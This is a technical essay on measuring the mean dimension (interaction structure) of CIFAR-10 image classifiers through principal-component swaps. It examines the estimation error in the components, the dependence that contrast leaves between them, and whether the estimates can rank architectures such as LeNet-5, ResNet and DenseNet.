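In image data, a few components have most of the variance. Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, found that the 11th to 200th eigenvalues of CIFAR-10 images are nearly proportional to k^−1.35, where k is the eigenvalue's rank, so the 200th component has only about 2 per cent of the variance of the 11th. They centred the pixels but did not mention dividing each by its standard deviation, which could change the exponent somewhat. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) gives an example with galaxy images of 4,096 pixels. The first 23 components account for 80 per cent of the variance and the first 356 for 95 per cent, which leaves 5 per cent for the other 3,740.

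A few component swaps therefore change an image greatly, while most barely alter it. Measured in standardised pixels, swapping component i moves an image by an average squared distance of 2λᵢ, compared with 2 for swapping any pixel. The total over all components equals the total over all pixels, because the eigenvalues add up to d. A component with a small eigenvalue can still get a large index if the network is very sensitive to it.

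The inverse map never divides by the eigenvalues, so tiny ones do not make it unstable. If an eigenvalue is zero, its component has the same value in every image, so swapping it changes nothing and its index is zero. This happens when one pixel is a copy of another. Then z₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2 is always zero, and the functions x₁ and 11x₁ − 10x₂ both get an index of 1 for z₁ and 0 for z₂. Component swaps never separate a pixel from its copy, so they cannot distinguish the two functions as pixel swaps can. In this respect, the inverse PCA layer moves the analysis from being true to the model towards being true to the data.

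A pixel that never varies cannot be standardised, because that would mean dividing by its standard deviation, which is zero. The corner pixels of MNIST digits, for example, are practically always black. The analyst can leave such pixels out of the PCA and hold them at their constant value, which does not affect any prediction on the dataset.

### Estimating components from limited data

The analyst never knows the true covariance matrix and has to estimate it from the available images. The estimated components are exactly uncorrelated on those images, however few images there are, but some correlation remains on new ones. *A Guide for Sparse PCA* cites a result by Johnstone and Lu that the estimated first eigenvector approaches the true one only if the number of variables becomes negligible compared with the number of samples. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 values per image and 50,000 training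 images, the ratio of variables to samples is about 0.06. With only 1,000 images, it would be about 3, and at least 2,073 of the estimated eigenvalues would be exactly zero, even if every true eigenvalue were positive.

The leading components of images are the easiest to estimate. *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (2026) attributes this to the large eigenvalues of broad, slowly varying patterns, which take few samples to recover. Later components are harder because their eigenvalues are close together. Sihag and colleagues bound the probability that an estimated eigenvector overlaps noticeably with the wrong true eigenvector. The bound is proportional to 1/(n·gap²), where n is the number of images and the gap is the difference between the two eigenvalues.

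A rough calculation suggests that most of the 3,072 principal components estimated from CIFAR-10 are mixtures of several true ones, and that a different sample of images would give different mixtures. For normally distributed data, the standard error of an estimated eigenvalue is about √(2/n) of its size, or 0.6 per cent with 50,000 images. If the eigenvalues fall as k^−1.35, the k-th and the next one differ by about 1.35/k of their size, which is less than the standard error from roughly the 210th component onwards.

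Such mixtures remain nearly uncorrelated because the components involved have nearly equal variances. But the mean dimension can depend on which mixture the analyst gets. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent normal components with equal variances, and let the output be z₁z₂, which has a mean dimension of 2. Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees gives a = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and b = (z₁ − z₂)/√2, which are also independent and are equally valid principal components. In these coordinates, the output is (a² − b²)/2, which has a mean dimension of 1.

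An analyst can check how much this instability matters by computing W separately from two halves of the dataset and comparing the mean dimensions. If they differ, the analyst can treat a block of components with similar eigenvalues as a single input and swap them together, since rotations within the block then have no effect. Sihag and colleagues mention research that groups components this way, on the hypothesis that a group is more stable than its members if its eigenvalues are well separated from the rest. The eigenvalues of image data rarely have such clear gaps, so the choice of blocks would be somewhat arbitrary. The unstable components also account for little of the images' variance, so they may hardly affect the result unless the network relies heavily on fine detail.

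## What has the inverse PCA layer shown about image classifiers?

Nobody knows the true mean dimension of an image classifier, so an estimate of it is hard to check. Hahn and colleagues therefore first tested their estimator on problems with independent inputs, where an analyst can swap inputs directly and does not need PCA.

### Checks on independent inputs

For the Ishigami function, the estimates averaged 1.241, with a standard deviation of 0.0066. The true value is 1.24 because the interaction between x₁ and x₃ accounts for 24 per cent of the variance. About 200 sample points were enough to get close to it. Hahn and colleagues got similar results when they added seven irrelevant random inputs and retrained the network. This is reassuring because the estimate is a sum over all inputs, so small errors from the irrelevant ones could have accumulated.

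The second check used Level E, a simulation of an underground nuclear waste site. It takes 12 uncertain inputs, such as the length of a rock layer, and computes the largest radiation dose that people would receive as the waste leaks out over geological time. Hahn and colleagues trained a two-layer network on 50,000 runs of the simulation, and it explained about 97 per cent of the variance in the dose. The dominant inputs were the flow rate of the stream, with a total index of 66 per cent of the variance, and the water velocity in the first rock layer, with 63 per cent. These add up to 129 per cent, so interactions involving both inputs must account for at least 29 per cent of the variance.

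The preprint gives a mean dimension of about 2.10 for this network, but the twelve indices it lists add up to 2.01. Rounding could explain a gap of at most 0.06, so 2.10 is probably a misprint. According to Hahn and colleagues, the indices agree with earlier results for the simulation itself. This is a weaker check than testing on the Ishigami function, which has an exact answer. The estimated mean dimension rose early in training and levelled off after about 40 epochs (passes through the training data), when the network's errors also stopped falling.

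### Three architectures on CIFAR-10

For the image experiments, Hahn and colleagues trained each network on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs for 120 epochs and then put the inverse PCA layer in front of it. The output was again the loss, the negative log-probability of the true class. The loss is 0.11 if a network assigns the true class a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if it assigns 0.01. They chose the loss because it combines all ten class scores into one number.

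| Network | Mean dimension | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 2.97 | 29.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 5.55 | 19.2 |
| ResNet-101 | 7.91 | 21.6 |

All three networks classified every training image correctly. The table takes the test errors of DenseNet-121 and ResNet-101 from a later chapter of Hahn's thesis, because the preprint and an earlier chapter give the two values the other way round. The later chapter is more plausible because ResNet-101 had an error of 21.2 per cent in a separate experiment.

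These mean dimensions are tiny compared with the 3,072 components. If the components were independent, the bound in Owen's slides would mean that interactions of 100 or more components account for at most about 7 per cent of the variance, even for ResNet-101. Hahn and colleagues note that the low mean dimensions agree with what Hoyt and Owen found on noise images.

The mean dimension grew during training in all three networks. In LeNet-5 it rose most steeply in the early epochs, while in the two deeper networks the interactions developed later. Training beyond 120 epochs did not change the values much. The networks already differed at the first measurement, after ten epochs. Without a measurement before training, we can't tell whether the differences came from the architectures themselves or from those first ten epochs.

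### Where the interactions arise

To find where in a network the interactions appear, Hahn and colleagues treated every neuron of LeNet-5 as an output and averaged the mean dimensions within each layer to get the layer average mean dimension (LAMD). They trained one version of the network with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero, and another with tanh, which smoothly maps values to between −1 and 1. A pooling step keeps the largest value in each small block of neighbouring neurons.

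| Step | LAMD with ReLU | LAMD with tanh |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 0.9991 | 0.9992 |
| Activation | 1.2382 | 1.1842 |
| Pooling | 1.0977 | 1.2396 |
| Second convolution | 0.9019 | 1.1179 |
| Activation | 1.7292 | 1.7165 |
| Pooling | 3.2240 | 2.0922 |
| First linear layer | 0.7864 | 1.1820 |
| Activation | 2.3429 | 1.3971 |
| Second linear layer (class scores) | 0.8875 | 1.1484 |
| Loss | 2.6912 | 3.1786 |

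(Values below 1 are impossible for a true mean dimension and come from the dependence that remains between components.)

ReLU raised the average more than tanh at all three activation steps, by 0.24, 0.83 and 1.56 against 0.19, 0.60 and 0.22. Hahn and colleagues found a similar contrast in an untrained network with 200 independent normal inputs, whose output had a mean dimension of 1.86 with ReLU and 1.05 with tanh. But in the Ishigami networks, tanh caused the larger increase in the second layer.

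A short calculation helps to explain this. Let a neuron's input m be the sum of many small, independent normal contributions, with a total variance of s², and let f be the activation. Swapping one contribution changes the output by the change in m times the slope f′, so the total indices add up to s²E[f′(m)²]. The mean dimension of the neuron's output is therefore approximately

s²E[f′(m)²] / Var(f(m)).

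If m has mean zero, this gives 1.47 for ReLU, whatever the size of s, but the result for tanh depends on s. With standard normal inputs and the default starting weights in PyTorch, the software Hahn and colleagues used, s is about 0.58. Tanh is almost a straight line over that range, and the formula gives 1.05. If training increased s to 5, tanh would act almost like a switch between −1 and 1, and the formula would give 3.1. So the low value for the untrained tanh network probably reflects its small starting weights, and tanh can create more interaction than ReLU once the weights are large.

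The formula may also explain why the average falls from 3.22 to 0.79 at the first linear layer of the ReLU network. A ReLU neuron that responds to only 1 per cent of images has a mean dimension of about 4.7, although its output hardly varies. Such a neuron counts as much as any other in the LAMD but contributes little to the weighted sums in the next layer.

The last step in the table goes from the ten class scores, whose mean dimension averages about 1 in both versions, to the loss, whose mean dimension is about 3. On this measure, LeNet-5's scores are close to sums of contributions from single components, and most of the interaction in the loss arises when it is computed from the scores. Hoyt and Owen saw a similar jump when the softmax turned scores into probabilities. Hahn and colleagues did not repeat the layer analysis for ResNet-101 or DenseNet-121 because of the computing time, so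 we don't know how much of those networks' higher mean dimensions comes from this step.

The ReLU network's final value of 2.69 also differs from the 2.97 for LeNet-5 in the main comparison. Hahn found that results from repeated experiments with LeNet-5 differed by no more than about 0.1, so the two figures probably come from slightly different versions of the network.

### Problems with using the loss

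One problem with the loss is that its mean dimension depends on how confident the network is. Take images of a single class, and let m be the margin by which the score of the correct class exceeds that of its only rival. Suppose that m is again a sum of many small, independent normal contributions, and that it is positive for 80 per cent of the images. The loss is

log(1 + e^(−cm)),

where a larger c means larger scores and a more confident network. If c is tiny, the loss is almost a straight line in m, so its mean dimension is about 1. If c is very large, the loss is close to zero for correctly classified images and to −cm for the others. By the formula above, its mean dimension is then about 2.1. Yet changing c does not change any classification or add any interaction to the scores.

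Training usually increases c, because larger scores reduce the loss further even when a network classifies every training image correctly. Rising confidence may therefore explain some of the growth in mean dimension during training, and differences in confidence may explain some of the differences between architectures. An analyst could check this by rescaling all the networks' scores to the same typical size before computing the loss.

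The other problem is that the loss depends on both the image and its true class, but a swap changes only the image. If the loss depended only on the class, and was high for every cat and low for every ship, it would vary across the dataset but no swap would change it, so the estimated mean dimension would be zero.

Keeping the old label can also make the estimate too high. Suppose an image has one component, z, which is standard normal, and its true class is A when z is positive and B when z is negative. Let the output be −z for class A and z for class B, so that on real data it equals −|z|, which has a variance of 0.363. Replacing z with an independent draw z′ while keeping the old label changes the output by z′ − z or its negative, so half the mean squared change is 1. The estimated mean dimension is 1/0.363, or about 2.75, although a function of one input has a mean dimension of 1.

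This error disappears if the output depends on many components with small effects, because a single swap then rarely changes the image's correct class. It could matter for the leading components, which change an image a lot. Swaps are also not exact for the loss even when the components are independent, because the swapped image and the old label may not match. A class score depends only on the image, so using the ten scores as separate outputs, as Hoyt and Owen did, would avoid the problem.

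### Does mean dimension rise with complexity?

Hahn and colleagues conclude that larger and more complex networks have higher mean dimensions. To test this within one family, they trained ResNets of five depths:

| Layers | Mean dimension | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 6.14 | 22.43 |
| 34 | 6.29 | 21.47 |
| 50 | 7.65 | 20.98 |
| 101 | 8.06 | 21.19 |
| 152 | 7.80 | 22.20 |

The paper describes mean dimension as increasing with depth up to about 50 layers. But depth does not explain the differences between families, because DenseNet-121 has 121 layers and a mean dimension of 5.55, lower than ResNet-18's.

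The number of weights fits better, but not completely. DenseNet-121 has about 7 million, fewer than the 11 million or so in ResNet-18, and LeNet-5 has far fewer than either. But the largest jump in the table is between ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, which are close in size, with about 21 and 24 million weights. A change in design could have caused this jump, because ResNet-50 and the deeper versions use a building block with three convolutions instead of two.

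Among networks with the same building block, the effect of depth is unclear. The mean dimension rose by 0.15 from 18 to 34 layers, but ResNet-101's mean dimension also differed by 0.15 between the first experiment (7.91) and this one (8.06), with no change in depth. From 50 to 152 layers, the mean dimension rose and then fell. The table has only one result for each depth, so the increase from 18 to 34 layers could be chance. Training each network five or ten times would settle the question.

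Hahn and colleagues also suggest, as an idea for future research, that a plateau in the mean dimension might indicate when further layers stop being useful. The test error was indeed lowest at 50 layers. However, with 10,000 test images, each error rate has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, so the networks with 34, 50 and 101 layers are hard to tell apart. An error of about 21 per cent is also high for a ResNet on CIFAR-10, where well-trained versions get well under 10 per cent.

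Mean dimension can also fall as a network grows. When Demyanenko and colleagues widened ResNet-18 from one channel in the first block to 20, its Boolean mean dimension peaked and then declined. They used random binary inputs and some wrong training labels, so this result does not directly contradict the results with principal components, but it is evidence against a general rule that bigger networks have higher mean dimensions.

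### A different way of training

The thesis provides another test by keeping each architecture fixed and changing how it learns. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual method, repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on a small batch of images. In replicated stochastic gradient descent, several copies of the network learn at once from different batches. The total loss includes a penalty

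γ Σᵣ |θ̄ − θᵣ|²,

where θᵣ contains the weights of copy r and θ̄ is the average over all copies. The factor γ increases during training and pulls the copies together, and their average becomes the final network. The copies are unlikely to get stuck in the same narrow minimum of the loss, so the method favours wide minima, where small changes to the weights do little harm. Earlier research had linked wide minima to better performance on new data.

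Hahn used three copies and compared the results with those of ordinary training:

| Network | Mean dimension, ordinary | Mean dimension, replicated | Test error, ordinary (%) | Test error, replicated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 2.97 | 2.56 | 29.54 | 26.68 |
| ResNet-101 | 7.91 | 8.55 | 21.58 | 19.23 |
| DenseNet-121 | 5.55 | 7.24 | 19.17 | 17.20 |

Replicated training reduced the test error of all three networks by 2 to 3 percentage points, but the mean dimension fell in one and rose in the other two. One therefore cannot tell from a change in mean dimension whether a network has become better at classifying new images. Hahn likewise concludes that the training method and the mean dimension have no systematic relationship.

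The mean dimension can also change without any change in architecture. DenseNet-121 has the same layers and number of weights in both columns, but its mean dimension rose by 30 per cent, more than the 25 per cent difference between ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. For LeNet-5, the drop of 0.41 is well above the variation of about 0.1 between repeated experiments. Hahn does not report repeated experiments for the two larger networks.

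In all three architectures, the mean dimension increased more smoothly during replicated training. Hahn attributes this to the search for wide minima.

### Newer models

No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to apply the inverse PCA layer or mean dimension to newer models. The networks in the 2022 experiments are small by today's standards, since even ResNet-152 has only about 58 million weights. Nobody has shown whether the findings hold for transformers, the architecture behind current language models and many image models.

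*Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) discusses a related quantity, total influence, which is the sum of the total indices when the inputs are random values of −1 and 1. Dividing total influence by the variance gives the Boolean mean dimension. The theory of total influence is difficult to extend to the real-valued functions that neural networks compute, so the paper's experiments use geometric influence, a different measure for smooth functions.

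Researchers have also applied the functional ANOVA to language models. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) splits the internal vectors of Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma models into terms for three factors of the prompt and their interactions. Three factors give only eight terms, including the constant, so researchers can calculate each one and don't need to summarise the interactions in a single number.

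The method most similar to component swaps is one for studying the internal parts of language models. In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) replace the output of one part of a model, such as the fully connected network within a layer, with that part's output for another prompt. They measure how much this changes the model's margin between the correct answer and a wrong one. Half the mean squared change, divided by the variance of the margin, gives an index like those from pixel swaps. They then set the same output to zero and compare the effect with that of the replacement.

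In a test of factual recall with GPT-2 small, the swap index ranked the fully connected network in the first layer as the most important of 24 parts. Three standard methods ranked it between ninth and thirteenth. The network's index was 2.3 times as high when Guo and colleagues swapped its output as when they set it to zero, so giving the model the wrong information disrupted the answer more than removing the information.

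The parts of a language model are far from independent, because later layers work on the outputs of earlier ones. Guo and colleagues therefore take each replacement from one of the ten most similar prompts, judged by the margin and each layer's contribution to it. They also treat any total index above 1 as a warning that the replacements have produced unrealistic activations, since the index cannot exceed 1 when inputs are independent.

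However, an index below 1 does not guarantee that the swaps are realistic. For the two neighbouring pixels with a correlation of 0.95, each pixel's τ′ is 10 times the output variance if the function is their difference, but only 0.26 times if it is their sum. The swapped images are the same in both cases, but only the difference would trigger the warning.

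## Are principal components independent enough?

PCA sets the covariances between components to zero but does not address other kinds of dependence. Hahn and colleagues acknowledge that the inputs of their extended network are not "strictly independent", but argue that analysts can still use the estimates to compare networks and follow their training. Whether analysts can do so depends on what dependence PCA leaves in photographs and whether it affects all networks alike.

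### What PCA leaves behind

The multi-information measures the total dependence among a set of quantities:

I = H(z₁) + … + H(z_d) − H(z₁, …, z_d),

where H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. I is zero if the quantities are independent and positive otherwise. Lyu and Simoncelli (2009), in *Nonlinear Extraction of Independent Components of Natural Images Using Radial Gaussianization*, split it into two parts. One part depends only on the covariance matrix C:

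½(log C₁₁ + … + log C_dd − log det C).

The paper's main text omits the factor ½, but a formula in the appendix includes it. For two normally distributed pixels with a correlation of 0.95, this part is 1.68 bits. After PCA, C is diagonal, so its determinant is the product of its diagonal entries and the expression is zero.

The rest of the multi-information reflects how far the joint distribution is from normal, beyond what the separate distributions of the components account for. This part is zero for normal data, so PCA makes the components of such data independent. For other data, PCA can lower or raise this part, because it chooses its axes from the covariances alone.

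In photographs, much of the remaining dependence comes from contrast. Moving every pixel of a photograph halfway towards that pixel's average over the dataset halves every principal component. Since photographs differ in contrast, most components tend to be far from zero in some photographs and close to zero in others. If one component is far from zero, others probably are too, but we can't predict their signs. The covariances are zero because the positive and negative cases cancel.

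*On the Suitable Domain for SVM Training in Image Coding* (2013) describes this pattern in terms of energy, the square of a filter's response. Even after PCA on blocks of an image, a filter's energy is still correlated with the energy of filters with similar scale and orientation.

*Do Generalized-Gamma Scale Mixtures of Normals Fit Large Image Datasets?* (2025) applies Fourier and wavelet transforms to several types of image and finds that the covariances between the resulting components have a relative size of only about 0.00001. The paper reports no evidence against independence for these two transforms. But a test based only on covariances would miss components whose magnitudes rise and fall together.

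### Measurements on photographs

Lyu and Simoncelli measured the dependence between pairs of pixels in ten greyscale photographs, after taking the logarithm of each pixel's intensity and subtracting the average of its surroundings. PCA removed only about 20 per cent of the multi-information between pixels close together, and even less between pixels farther apart. A nonlinear transform that rescales the combined magnitude of the two values removed nearly all of it for pairs less than 16 pixels apart. The transform changes only this magnitude, so most of the dependence must have been the kind that contrast produces.

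The 20 per cent figure is probably too low for unprocessed pixels, because subtracting the local average had already removed much of the covariance. *Temporal Adaptation Enhances Efficient Contrast Gain Control on Natural Images* attributes a substantial part of the redundancy in natural images to correlations, which PCA removes. The inverse PCA layer therefore deals with a large part of the problem but leaves a non-negligible part.

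A better choice of axes would hardly help. In *Factorial coding of natural images*, Bethge (2006) compared PCA with several other linear transforms on patches of 2 by 2 to 16 by 16 pixels. These included independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for the axes that make the components as independent as possible, and a transform that removes the correlations but otherwise chooses its axes at random. The multi-information differed by 5 per cent or less between the transforms that remove correlations, and the extra gain from ICA was always below 2 per cent.

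Other researchers had reported gains from ICA of more than 100 per cent, the largest for colour images. In *Natural Image Coding in V1*, Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2008) therefore repeated the comparison on the same colour images with an improved ICA algorithm. The gain over a random choice of axes was about 3 per cent for both colour and greyscale. They also found that a two-parameter model fitted the patches better than ICA's model of independent components. In the two-parameter model, the probability of a patch depends only on the overall magnitude of its decorrelated components, so all directions are equivalent and rotating the axes can't reduce the dependence between components. The components are independent only if the distribution is normal.

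Lyu and Simoncelli tested larger groups of components for dependence using kurtosis, the average fourth power of a quantity's deviation from its mean, divided by its squared variance. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and higher if extreme values are more common. A random weighted sum of many independent quantities is nearly normal, so its kurtosis should be close to 3. In blocks of up to 15 by 15 filtered pixels, the kurtosis of such sums was consistently higher than in artificial data whose components had the same individual distributions but were independent. We would expect this if contrast makes all the components in a block large at the same time, because adding them up then doesn't average out the extremes. Neurons also compute weighted sums, so the same dependence affects their inputs.

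These studies used small patches or nearby pixels, whereas each principal component of CIFAR-10 can extend over the whole image. Lyu and Simoncelli found that dependence fades with distance, and that filtered pixels more than about 32 pixels apart are nearly independent. This gives little reason to think that principal components are independent, because two components that cover the same 32 by 32 image both respond to its overall contrast. In their preprint, Hahn and colleagues do not measure how strongly their squared components are correlated, though this would be easy to compute.

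### Two components with a shared scale

A small example shows how this dependence distorts the mean dimension. Let a and b be independent standard normal variables, and let s be a random scale, independent of both, that represents the contrast of the image. The two components are

z₁ = s·a and z₂ = s·b, with E[s²] = 1 and E[s⁴] = 2.

Each component has variance 1, and their covariance is E[s²]·E[a]·E[b] = 0, so PCA has nothing left to remove. Their squares, however, are correlated:

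- the variance of z₁² is E[s⁴]·E[a⁴] − 1 = 2 · 3 − 1 = 5, and the same for z₂²;
- the covariance of z₁² and z₂² is E[s⁴]·E[a²]·E[b²] − 1 = 2 − 1 = 1.

The function z₁² + z₂² has no interactions, so its mean dimension should be 1. Swapping z₁ replaces it with an independent value from the same distribution, and half the mean squared change in the output is the variance of z₁², which is 5. The same holds for z₂, so the indices sum to 10. But z₁² and z₂² have covariance 1, so the variance of the output is 5 + 5 + 2 · 1 = 12, and the estimated mean dimension is 10/12, or about 0.83.

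The function z₁² − z₂² also has no interactions. Its indices again sum to 10, but its variance is 5 + 5 − 2 · 1 = 8, so the estimate is 10/8 = 1.25. This is the same error as with the sum and difference of two correlated pixels, except that it now comes from the correlation between the squares.

The error can grow quickly with the number of components. For the sum of d squares that share a scale, the estimate is 5/(d + 4), which is 0.36 for ten components and 0.05 for a hundred. Even weak dependence can cause a large error when there are many components. If E[s⁴] is 1.1, the correlation between any two squares is about 0.04, yet the estimate for a hundred components is 0.19.

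A linear function still gets exactly 1, and so does z₁³ + z₂³, because the two cubes are uncorrelated. They are uncorrelated because the signs of z₁ and z₂ are independent, and reversing the sign of a component reverses the sign of its cube. The distortion therefore depends on whether a function responds to the magnitudes of the components or only to their signed values.

The shared scale also makes some swapped images unrealistic. A component from a high-contrast photograph can be far too strong for a low-contrast one, where it might look like a ripple across a smooth sky. If s² follows an exponential distribution, which has the averages required above, about 9 per cent of swapped values are more than three times the scale s of the image that receives them, compared with about 0.3 per cent of the original values. Swapping components is still much better than swapping single pixels, which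 made about half of the new values that extreme in the earlier example with two neighbouring pixels.

### Why LeNet-5 scores below one

In LeNet-5 with ReLU activations, three layers had average mean dimensions below 1, the minimum for independent inputs: 0.90 at the second convolution, 0.79 at the first linear layer and 0.89 at the second. These low values must come from dependence between the components, estimation error, or both.

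The first convolution's average of 0.999 is no evidence that the components were independent, because any linear function of uncorrelated inputs gets 1.

Sampling error is probably too small to explain the low values. The code in Hahn's thesis estimates each variance from 9,999 values. The standard error of such an estimate, as a fraction of the variance, is roughly

√((κ − 1)/9,999),

where κ is the kurtosis. This is 1.4 per cent for a normal distribution and 4.4 per cent for a kurtosis of 20. For a shortfall of 21 per cent to be a single standard error, the kurtosis would have to exceed 400. Averaging over the neurons of a layer should reduce the error further, although not by much if their errors are strongly correlated.

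The code subtracts the average change, which lowers an estimate noticeably only if the components are dependent, so the subtraction isn't a separate explanation of the low values.

The tanh version of LeNet-5 had values of 1.12, 1.18 and 1.15 at the same three layers, with the same images and components. This is compatible with the explanation by dependence, because the example with a shared scale predicts different results for the two activations. ReLU(z) equals (z + |z|)/2, and the average of |z| rises with contrast. With s² exponential as before, the estimate is 0.92 for ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) and 0.55 for a sum of ten such terms. Reversing the sign of z reverses the sign of tanh(z), as with cubes, so the estimate is exactly 1 for a sum of any number of tanh terms.

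Real tanh networks don't have this exact symmetry, because they add constants before the activation and LeNet-5 also takes maxima in its pooling steps. The estimates for these networks can therefore be wrong too, and we can't detect an error from a value such as 1.18 alone, because it is in the permitted range. The estimate also depends on the weights. It is 1.10 for ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂), so neurons with balanced positive and negative weights can have values above 1 without any interaction.

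Dependence between components is thus the more likely cause of the low values. An analyst could check this by shuffling each component separately across the test images, which keeps its distribution but makes the components practically independent, and then repeating the estimate. Any value clearly below 1 after shuffling would be an estimation error. If all the values rose to 1 or more, dependence would be the cause.

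The low values also affect the comparison of activation functions. At the ReLU network's third activation step, the value rises by 1.56 from 0.79, but the starting value should have been at least 1. If the value after the activation is correct, the true rise is at most 1.34. That is still far more than with tanh, but the dependence could have distorted the value after the activation too.

### Can the estimates still rank networks?

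Hahn and colleagues defend the inverse PCA layer as a tool for comparing architectures and monitoring training, and Hahn's thesis also says that it allows relative comparisons. A biased measure can still rank networks correctly. If dependence lowered every network's mean dimension by 20 per cent, for example, their order would stay the same. The percentage could also vary between networks, as long as a higher true value always led to a higher estimate.

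Using the same images for every network does not guarantee this, because the bias also depends on the function. In the shared-scale example, z₁² + z₂² and z₁² − z₂² have the same mean dimension and the same inputs, but their estimates differ by a factor of 1.5.

Dependence can also reverse a ranking. Compare z₁² − z₂², which has no interactions, with the product z₁z₂, which consists entirely of one. For the product, the indices sum to 1 + E[s⁴] and the variance is E[s⁴]. The kurtosis of each component is 3E[s⁴], so it measures how much the scale varies:

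| Kurtosis of each component | Estimate for z₁² − z₂² | Estimate for z₁z₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (independent components) | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 6 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| 9 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 12 | 1.38 | 1.25 |

Above a kurtosis of 9, the function without interactions gets the higher estimate. Lyu and Simoncelli found kurtosis values up to about 16 for individual ICA components of small blocks of filtered image pixels. The principal components of CIFAR-10 may well have lower kurtosis, but even at 6, most of the difference between the two functions disappears.

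The estimate for ResNet-101 is 2.7 times that for LeNet-5, so dependence could explain the whole gap only if it inflated the first estimate by that factor relative to the second. This is possible, since the bias can be large when many components are involved, but it seems unlikely for two networks that use the same activation function and were trained on the same task with the same images.

The smaller gaps are much less reliable. ResNet-101's estimate is 1.43 times DenseNet-121's, which is less than the factor of 1.5 between the sum and the difference of squares. ResNet-34's estimate is only 2 per cent above ResNet-18's, so a tiny difference in bias could reverse their order. Comparisons between ReLU and tanh networks are also risky, because the two activations respond very differently to contrast.

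Monitoring one network during training is safer, because the architecture and images stay the same. But training changes the function, which may also change the bias. For example, a network might at first respond mainly to the total amount of detail in an image and later compare the detail in different patterns. In the simplest case, the function would change from z₁² + z₂² to z₁² − z₂², and the estimate would rise from 0.83 to 1.25 without any new interaction. This could explain some of the growth that Hahn and colleagues observed, but probably not all of it, since all three networks ended with estimates of about 3 or more.

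Hahn and colleagues checked their estimator against known answers only on problems with independent inputs, so those checks do not test the defence. An analyst could test it directly, without a neural network, by applying the swaps to simple functions of the real CIFAR-10 components, such as the sum of the squares of the first hundred, or the sum of the squares of fifty minus that of another fifty. Neither function has interactions, so any departure of the estimate from 1 beyond sampling error would measure the bias. Adding products of two or three components would show whether the estimator at least ranks functions with known interactions correctly.

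## What do results in principal components say about pixels?

Even if the dependence left by PCA were harmless, the estimates would be mean dimensions of the extended network, whose inputs are principal components. The output and its variance are unchanged, but the analysis divides that variance among components instead of pixels. Hahn and colleagues estimated a mean dimension of 7.91 for ResNet-101. If that figure is right, the average interaction involves about eight components, each of which can change all 3,072 values of a photograph.

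### What a component looks like

Three pixels in a row are enough to see the general pattern. Take the earlier correlations of 0.95 between neighbours and 0.90 between the outer two. The eigenvectors of their correlation matrix are:

| Component | Weights on the three pixels | Share of the pixels' variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57, 0.58, 0.57 | 95.6% |
| 2 | 0.71, 0, −0.71 | 3.3% |
| 3 | 0.41, −0.81, 0.41 | 1.1% |

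The leading component is almost exactly the average brightness. The next is a left-to-right gradient, and the last is a thin line that nearly matches the line filter from the earlier example.

If the correlation between two pixels depends only on the distance between them, and we ignore the borders, the eigenvectors are waves of light and dark across the whole image. Variance is largest for the longest waves and smallest for the shortest. In a colour photograph, the three channels tend to rise and fall together, so the leading components mostly change all three in the same direction.

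Each component is a wave across the whole photograph, so none corresponds to a wheel or an ear. Drawing one small spot takes many waves, which add up at the spot and cancel everywhere else. A high index for a trailing component therefore means that the output is sensitive to a fine ripple across the whole photograph, but doesn't show where fine detail matters. The heatmaps by Hahn and colleagues show locations, but they come from pixel swaps, so they can't explain the mean dimensions, which come from component swaps.

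### One function, two mean dimensions

The earlier example with two pixels showed that x₁x₂ is a sum of separate functions of the two components, while x₁² − x₂² equals 2z₁z₂. For standard normal pixels with any correlation ρ above zero, the mean dimensions in components are therefore 1 and 2. If ρ is zero, the pixels are independent and we can use them as inputs directly. The order is then reversed:

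| Function | In pixels, ρ = 0 | In components, ρ > 0 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | 2 | 1 |
| x₁² − x₂² | 1 | 2 |

None of these values is an error, because whether a function has interactions depends on which quantities we treat as the inputs.

At ρ = 0, the principal directions are arbitrary, because every direction has the same variance. Rotating the axes by an angle θ gives two new inputs that are also independent, and the mean dimensions become

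1 + cos²(2θ) for x₁x₂, and 1 + sin²(2θ) for x₁² − x₂².

They add up to 3 at every angle, so a rotation that makes one function simpler makes the other more complicated by the same amount.

A correlation of 0.001 is enough to fix the angle at 45 degrees. When an analyst moves from pixels at ρ = 0 to components at ρ = 0.001, the mean dimension of x₁x₂ falls from 2 to 1, although it would take around a million images to tell the two datasets apart.

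### How many pixels does a network combine?

The two mean dimensions can differ by much more than a factor of two. *Mean Dimension of Ridge Functions* (Hoyt and Owen, 2020) studies functions of the form g(θᵀx), where x contains d independent standard normal inputs and θ is a direction of length 1. The distribution of θᵀx is the same for every θ, so the output variance doesn't depend on θ. The mean dimension, however, is 1 if θ points along one input, and grows in proportion to √d if θ spreads evenly over all the inputs and g has a jump.

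Suppose an output is 1 when a photograph is brighter than average and 0 otherwise. If overall brightness is one of the principal components, the output's mean dimension in components is 1. If the inputs were instead 3,072 independent normal pixels, the mean dimension would be about 0.9√3,072, or 50.

A function that outputs 1 when one particular pixel is brighter than its average, and 0 otherwise, has a mean dimension of 1 if the inputs are independent pixels. If the inputs are principal components, the pixel's value is a weighted sum of all 3,072 of them, and swapping any one can push the sum across the threshold. The mean dimension is then roughly 20, assuming that the components are normal, that the variance of the kth component is proportional to k^−1.35 for every k, and that every component's pattern is equally strong at this pixel. This is more than twice the estimate for any of the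 image classifiers, even though the function depends on only one pixel.

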